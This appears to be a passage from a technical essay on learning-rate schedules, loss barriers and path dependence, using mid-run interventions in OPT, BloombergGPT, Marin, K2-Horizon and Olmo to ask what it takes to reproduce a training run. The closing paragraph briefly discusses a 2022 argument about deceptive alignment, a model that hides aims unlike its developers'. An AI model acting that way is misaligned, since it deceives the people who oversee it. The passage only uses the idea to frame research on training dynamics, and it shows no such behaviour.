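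### Unfinished training or a worse minimum

Naganuma and colleagues deliberately kept their training runs short because, by their account, most reasonable schedules reach similar losses if training lasts long enough. Training slightly longer on CIFAR-10 brings the training error to zero, but the best networks in the search still misclassified 6% of the training images when their runs ended. The difference between 0.063 and 0.092 may therefore show only how far each schedule got in the time allowed. That is the right thing to measure for someone with a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that cosine leads to a worse minimum.

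The size of the gap in final loss also doesn't show whether two schedules reached different minima. For example, we can start three runs at x = 2 on the loss with two minima that we worked out by hand earlier.

| Schedule | Loss after 10 steps | Loss in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| 0.1 throughout | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 for one step, then 0.1 | −0.44 | −0.46 |

After ten steps the first two runs differ by about 0.7, but that gap disappears with more training. The last two differ by only about 0.4, but they are in different valleys, so more training won't close the gap.

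Selecting schedules by test error or test perplexity gave similar results, with somewhat smaller base rates on CIFAR-10. The difficulty remains, because the budgets were just as short. Even if every schedule reached zero training error, the schedules would not necessarily be equivalent. In Li and colleagues' experiments, two starting rates led to networks more than five points apart in validation accuracy.

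### A test that separates the two

A short extension of each run can tell slow convergence from convergence to a worse minimum:

1. Train two networks from the same initial weights on the same batches, each with its own schedule.
2. Lower the learning rate in both to the same small value, low enough for training to converge.
3. Continue until the training loss is flat.
4. Measure the loss along the straight line between the two networks. Kiss and colleagues use 25 evenly spaced points.

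The order of the second and third steps matters because, at a larger constant rate, the loss can stay level for a long time before training converges. Sadrtdinov and colleagues saw this happen, and they counted a run as converged only when its training loss had fallen to 0.001.

The result depends on whether a gap in loss remains and whether there is a barrier.

| Gap in training loss | Barrier | Interpretation |
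|---|---|---|
| closes | none | one schedule was only slower |
| closes | present | different basins, equally good on the training data |
| remains | none | the worse run has not finished |
| remains | present | probably a worse minimum |

The third row follows from the definition of the barrier. Suppose network A has a higher loss than network B and the barrier between them is zero. A mixture with a small share ε of B then has a loss of at most L(A) − ε(L(A) − L(B)), which is below L(A). Moving slightly from A towards B therefore lowers the loss, so A can't be at a minimum. This argument requires the barrier to be measured from the straight line between the two losses, not from their mean.

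As with the copies in the previous section, a barrier means little without a control, such as two runs on the same schedule, one of them slightly perturbed. The test also needs enough seeds to show that the same schedule is consistently worse. Rescaling between layers can also create a barrier, and *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves that reordering the neurons does not always remove it. This could affect the image classifier in the search, because it has ReLU activations and no normalisation. Counting the images on which the two networks disagree would help to show whether a barrier matters.

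### Different constant rates from the same start

Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022) ran part of this test in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs at each of many constant learning rates. Every run used the same initial weights and batch order. The weights stayed on a sphere, as in the later work of Sadrtdinov and colleagues, so the effective learning rate was constant too.

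They then connected the final weights of runs with neighbouring learning rates and found high barriers between runs that had reached a low training loss. The runs at higher rates, up to the convergence threshold, also ended in flatter regions with lower test error. Because of the one-weight result, the barriers alone don't show that the learning rate determined the basin. The steady trend in sharpness and test error is better evidence of an effect, and the overall pattern also held when every run had its own seed.

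Kodryan and colleagues also found a way to recognise a run that is merely slow, without any extra training. They plotted sharpness and test error against training loss instead of against time. At the lowest learning rates the curves coincided, so those runs were following the same path and had covered less of it in 1,000 epochs. At higher rates, the curves separated and then ran parallel at low loss. If the curves for two schedules coincide, the runs are probably at different points on the same path.

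The study also supports the second step of the test. As in the later experiments of Sadrtdinov and colleagues, a converging run stayed in its basin when its learning rate fell. But after training at rates far above the convergence threshold, different small rates led to minima of different sharpness. For such runs, the shared small rate helps determine where training ends, so it would be wise to repeat the test with a second small rate.

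In their runs with cosine decay, a standard ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs did best with starting rates between 0.02 and 0.5. Training was probably unfinished at 0.5 and above, because the rate stayed high for so long that too few epochs were left at low rates for the loss to come down. A longer run might well have closed much of the gap with the best runs, as an extra stage at a moderate rate did for Sadrtdinov and colleagues.

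## Repeating a language-model run whose learning rate was changed midway

Naganuma and colleagues fixed every schedule before training started, as a search over thousands of short runs requires. A team that trains a large language model usually gets one run, which lasts weeks or months. If the loss shoots up partway through, the team intervenes, often by lowering the learning rate. The schedule the run followed then partly reflects what went wrong. Anyone who repeats the run has to decide whether to copy those interventions, although the second run may never have the problems that prompted them.

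### Learning rates lowered by hand

A well-known early example of a run whose learning rate was changed midway is OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that Meta trained on 992 GPUs. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (*OPT*, 2022) planned to raise the learning rate to 0.00012 over 2,000 steps, then lower it linearly to a tenth of that value over 300 billion tokens. But the loss diverged more than once, and they found that training recovered if they restarted from an earlier checkpoint at a lower rate. The paper plots the resulting schedule, and Meta released a logbook of the run.

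Choosing a restart point took judgement. OPT's training kept the weights as 16-bit numbers, a precision at which very small gradients can round to zero, so the software multiplied the loss by a scale factor that it adjusted automatically. The divergences tended to coincide with this factor collapsing towards zero and the last layer's activations spiking. Zhang and colleagues therefore restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink again. Nobody could have listed those points in advance, because they depended on how training went afterwards.

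They changed more than the learning rate. Early in training they lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3. They switched from AdamW to plain SGD, then switched back when progress stalled. They also reset the loss scale, which fixed some divergences, and moved to a newer version of the training software. Hardware faults caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by their estimate, more than 70 automatic ones.

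Late in the training of *BloombergGPT* (2023), a model for financial text, the team cut the learning rate three times. The validation loss (the loss on held-out text) was flat or rising after step 115,500, so they reduced the rate to two thirds of its value. They halved it at step 129,900, when they also began to switch off a random 10% of activations during training, and halved it again at step 137,100. If each cut applied to the current rate, the last 2,100 steps ran at a sixth of the rate before the first cut. The published loss curve leaves out partial runs that the team overwrote after going back to a checkpoint.

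Slow progress can also prompt a cut in the learning rate. *MiniLingua* (2025), which trained a small model for European languages, held the rate at 0.0025 for 40,000 steps and then lowered it to 0.0005 because improvements were slowing. The cut came only about 46,000 steps into a run of 715,000.

### Marin's changes of plan

Marin, a Stanford project that develops language models in the open, began training a model with 8 billion weights without a finished recipe, expecting to change it along the way. The run had five phases, none planned in advance.

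| Tokens (trillions) | Learning rate | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.7 | 0.001, with regular short decays | starting recipe |
| 2.7 to 3.78 | 0.0017 | new hardware allowed batches three times as large |
| 3.78 to 4.78 | falls from 0.0017 to 0.00017 | the original data were running out |
| 4.78 to 11.1 | back to 0.0017 within 2,000 steps, then constant | more training time became available |
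| 11.1 to 12.75 | falls from 0.0017 to 0.000017, then constant | time was running out |

The second rate is √3 times the first, following a rule of thumb for tripling the batch size. The sudden rise in learning rate at the start of the fourth phase caused only a small jump in the loss, though the team had expected a large one. The loss soon settled slightly below its level before the decay.

Before the last phase, the team tried lower final learning rates on side branches of the run. When they lowered the rate from 0.00017 to 0.000017, the training loss slowly rose. They traced the rise to the output layer's weights, which kept growing, and stopped it with a small penalty on the model's raw outputs. They then used the penalty in the final phase of the main run. A record of the main run alone would therefore not show why the last phase was set up this way.

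The next model, with 32 billion weights and a peak rate of 0.0007, was less stable, with many spikes in the loss. Marin lowered the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2 at about step 56,400. At step 72,233 the team added a cap on unusually large updates, but accidentally switched it off from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, which may have made things worse. By step 80,000 they could no longer avoid the spikes. They tried rebuilding the optimiser's internal state from the last good checkpoint, and separately tried the optimiser Muon with a rate of 0.002. Both attempts soon failed, and the team discarded them.

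The Marin 32B developers finally kept the weights from step 80,000 but added a normalisation step inside the attention layers and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the loss stopped spiking and was back on its expected course within about 10 billion tokens.

The team then ran the final decay twice from the checkpoint at step 160,000, with the same learning rates. In the first attempt, the training data accidentally included test questions from a mathematics benchmark, and the shuffling method produced long stretches of similar text. For the second, the team fixed both problems and changed the mix of mathematics and code. The second model scored 42.7% on a coding test, compared with 29.3% for the first. The learning rates alone would therefore not be enough to repeat either run.

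### A schedule that responds to the run

Some of these changes are easy to copy. Marin's first model moved to a higher learning rate because new hardware arrived, and a second run could do the same after the same number of tokens, whatever its seed. But BloombergGPT's first learning-rate cut followed a plateau in its validation loss. With another seed, the plateau might begin 10,000 steps earlier or later, or the loss might keep falling.

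There are two ways to repeat such a run with a new seed. One is to replay the recorded schedule and cut the learning rate at step 115,500 regardless of the loss. This tests whether the schedule itself gives good results. The other is to apply the same rule again and cut the rate when the loss stops falling. This tests the whole procedure but can produce a different schedule, and nobody can apply the rule again exactly if it was an engineer's judgement.

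In the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)², replaying a run's learning-rate schedule can lead to a different minimum than reapplying the rule that produced the schedule. Suppose a run starts with a learning rate of 0.3, and a rule restarts it at 0.1 if the loss ever exceeds 2.7. From (3, 0.1), the loss peaks at 2.60, so the learning rate stays at 0.3 and the run ends at a minimum with a sharpness of 2.7. From (3, 0.2), the loss reaches 2.88 at the fourth step, so the rule restarts the run at 0.1 and it ends at a sharpness of 9.2. If the second run had replayed the first run's schedule instead, it would have stayed at 0.3 and ended at a sharpness of 3.0.

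Large runs already use automatic rules of this kind. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For the largest, with 375 billion weights, a program read the recent training loss every 30 minutes. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and passed 1.2 at least once, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint saved before the spike. Engineers could also choose an earlier checkpoint manually. Over 450,000 steps, the run went back more than 250 steps on 40 occasions, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike. In the first 210,000 steps, 69% of spikes occurred in training that the team later discarded.

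These rollbacks did not change the learning rate, and the run repeated the same steps. That can help only if the repeat differs in some way from the original. Near step 199,500, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run went back to the checkpoint at step 199,500. Of the next six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there again. An attempt from step 196,000 passed without trouble, as did four later attempts from step 199,500. Since attempts from the same checkpoint had different outcomes, they cannot have been numerically identical.

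The planned schedule may influence how many interventions a run needs. Five of the K2-Horizon models kept the learning rate at its peak throughout pre-training, and between 43% and 67% of their spikes fell in the first 40% of the run. The smallest model, which used cosine decay, had 91% of its spikes in the same period. The K2 team suspect that the lower rate suppressed later spikes, though the models also differ in size and data. The number of interventions varied even between models trained on the same batches at every step. The 7-billion-weight model was rolled back 43 times, and the 32-billion-weight model 13 times.

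The Allen Institute for AI trains its Olmo models with an optimiser that skips any step with an abnormally large gradient, as *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) describes. Skipping a step has the same effect on the weights as setting the learning rate to zero for that step, and which steps are skipped depends on the run's gradients.

### Switching the rate in matched runs

The long-run effect of changing the learning rate is easier to study when every run starts from the same weights. Subramanian, Ganapathiraman and Barrett (2024) ran such a test, called SkipLR, in *Hop, skip, jump to Convergence*. For each seed, they trained a model three times with plain SGD, at a low constant rate, at a high constant rate, and with a switch from the low rate to the high one partway through. They then checked whether the switched run's loss came within 1% of the high-rate run's loss. The table shows the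 switches from 0.000001 to 0.001.

| Model | Task | Steps | Seeds | Runs that caught up | Median step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 base | translation | 1,000 | 100 | 98% | 525 |
| RoBERTa Large | finding names in text | 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 410 |
| GPT-2 | predicting text | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 200 |
| Gemma 2B | predicting text | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 780 |
| Gemma 2B | predicting text | 10,000 | 100 | 100% | 2,540 |
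| Phi-3 3.8B | predicting text | 10,000 | 5 | 100% | 1,000 |

In the 1,000-step runs, the learning rate switched at step 200. Subramanian and colleagues also trained Phi-3 from scratch for 20,000 steps, with switches between the same two rates at steps 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000. The loss again moved towards the curve of the new rate.

The result is weaker than it looks, because the low rate is a thousand times smaller than the high one. Two hundred steps at 0.000001 add up to a fifth of a single step at 0.001, and even 10,000 would equal only ten. The weights have hardly moved by the time of the switch, so the run is in effect a copy of the high-rate run that starts 200 steps late. Loss curves flatten as they fall, so the gap shrinks over time, as it would for any slower run. GPT-2 caught up at the step of the switch for every seed, which suggests that the two rates had hardly produced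 different losses by then. The manual changes in OPT and BloombergGPT instead lowered the rate, after the models had already learned a great deal at the higher one.

Subramanian and colleagues also prove that the curves must come together, but their theorem assumes that the loss on every batch is strongly convex. Two runs at the same rate then approach each other exponentially. If they are a distance d apart at the switch, they are within ε of each other after at most

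(1/κ) ln(c·d/ε)

units of training time, where κ is the minimum curvature and c is a constant. Such a loss has only one minimum, so the assumption rules out the possibility that matters for path dependence, which is that the two runs settle at different minima. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover the loss surfaces of modern language models.

The experiments compared only losses, and models with equal losses can have different weights, as in the two-weight network. Such models can also behave differently, because the loss is an average. If a test contains equal amounts of legal text and computer code, a model with a loss of 1 on legal text and 3 on code has the same average loss as a model with a loss of 3 on legal text and 1 on code.

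Late in the training of *K2-Horizon*'s 3.7-billion-weight model, its score on a broad knowledge test fell by about 28 percentage points and its score on school mathematics problems fell by about 15. The training loss did not spike at the same time, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. *Experiment 950*, a log from the Marin project, describes an early version of the project's 8-billion-weight model that had a decent loss and good benchmark scores but followed instructions badly after fine-tuning. The team first suspected the pre-training schedule. They then solved many of the problems by using a much higher learning rate in fine-tuning, and they also fixed some bugs, so the schedule was at most part of the cause.

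### Variation when the schedule stays the same

Two runs with the same schedule, seed and data can still produce different weights, because a GPU adds many numbers in parallel and the order can vary between runs. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order can affect the last digits. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

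Such differences are tiny, but in experiments by Kwok and colleagues, changing a single weight at the start was enough to send image classifiers to separate basins. Summers and Dinneen had found in 2021 that changing one initial weight by a single bit made their finished networks differ about as much as changing the seed did. In the same year, Zhuang and colleagues found that hardware and software noise hardly changed overall accuracy, but accuracy on some parts of the data varied much more. Removing the noise slowed training several-fold on some GPUs.

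Exact repetition is possible. Subramanian and colleagues trained a T5 model twice at each of seven learning rates on the same type of machine, and the loss curves coincided over all 1,000 steps. At a much larger scale, *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, from Google, describes how Marin's 8-billion-parameter run moved between different sets and types of Google's TPU chips and remained reproducible bit for bit after each interruption. This required random numbers computed by a fixed rule and a data system that can fetch any batch of the run again.

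Changing the seed changes the whole run, so the useful question is how much the scores vary. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this in *PolyPythias* (2025) by retraining small language models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training went much the same way for all but a few outlier seeds. All the runs followed a schedule fixed in advance, so the study does not show how much the results would vary if engineers had also responded to each run's problems.

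The spread between seeds determines how many runs it takes to compare two schedules. Let s be the standard deviation of the final loss across seeds, and d the true difference between the schedules. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about

16 (s/d)²

runs of each schedule. A difference as large as the spread takes 16 runs each, and a difference half as large takes 64. Nobody can afford that for a model the size of OPT-175B, so a single repeat with a slightly worse loss says little about whether a mid-run change of learning rate helped.

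### What a repeat can reproduce

People who say that they have reproduced a run can mean quite different things.

| Kind of reproduction | What has to agree | What the original team has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-identical | every weight, to the last digit | initial weights, every batch in order, states of the optimiser and random-number generators, exact code, software versions and hardware layout, the learning rate used at every step, every restart |
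| Statistical | average scores and their spread over many seeds | the recipe, the rule behind every intervention with its thresholds, the learning rate used at every step, the scores of all runs, including abandoned ones |
| Behavioural | answers to individual inputs, or particular abilities and failures | test inputs and the model's outputs on them, the final weights, the learning rate used at every step, the spread in behaviour between seeds |

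Two runs on the same schedule but with different seeds disagree on some inputs. If a repeat disagrees with the original run about as often as those two disagree with each other, it has reproduced the original's behaviour as well as a new run can.

Every row includes the learning rate because the published schedule often differs from the one the run followed. For the 7-billion-weight model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute planned a cosine decay over 5 trillion tokens, but stretched the second half so that the run would last 5.93 trillion. A reader who knew only the peak rate, the final rate and the total length would probably assume an ordinary cosine and, ignoring warmup, calculate a rate of 0.000198 after 2.5 trillion tokens. The actual rate was 0.000165. For the 32-billion-weight model, the team stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, before the decay had finished.

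Even a list of the rate at every step can miss changes that act like changes of rate. A skipped step should appear as a zero. Under plain SGD, shortening a gradient from length 5 to length 1 has the same effect as dividing the rate by five for that step, so the list should include that factor. The K2 team capped the gradient this way on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of their largest run. They also ended pre-training at the peak rate and, as a substitute for a decay, averaged the weights of the last four saved checkpoints, 1,500 steps apart, which a plot of the learning rate doesn't show. When the batch size changes during a run, as it did twice in Marin's first model, step numbers no longer correspond to fixed amounts of data, so the record needs token counts too.

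The record of a run should also include accidents. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model trained for thousands of steps without a safeguard that the team believed was on. The team wrote its account of the 8-billion-parameter run afterwards and warned that it might contain minor inaccuracies, so the logs and code from the run itself are a safer basis for repeating it.

With good records, others can build a controlled comparison years after the first run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) trained a second version of OLMo-2-1B, an earlier Allen Institute model, from the same initial weights and on the same batches, apart from some material inserted for the experiments. The new run followed the original learning rates for 90,000 steps, then lowered the rate to zero over 10,000 more. The original run had not decayed its learning rate at that point, so the researchers continued training from its step-90,000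 checkpoint with the same decay. Without this extra run, they could not have separated the effect of the inserted material from that of the decay.

Researchers in AI alignment, who study whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, ask a similar question. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger distinguished high path dependence, where similar training runs can produce models that work very differently inside, from low path dependence, where they all reach much the same solution. A finding about how one trained model works can safely be applied to a retrained one only if path dependence is low. Hubinger thought low path dependence was easier to analyse because the order in which a model learns things can be ignored. One reply objected that his analysis of high path dependence assumed that each step lowers the loss on all the data and that training never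 moves a model between states of equal loss. Under those assumptions, the order of the training data would make no difference, so the result would not depend on the path. Finite learning rates can violate the second assumption, as when a higher rate moved the two-weight network to another minimum with the same loss. *PolyPythias* suggests that path dependence is low for the average scores of small language models, but models with equal scores may still work differently.
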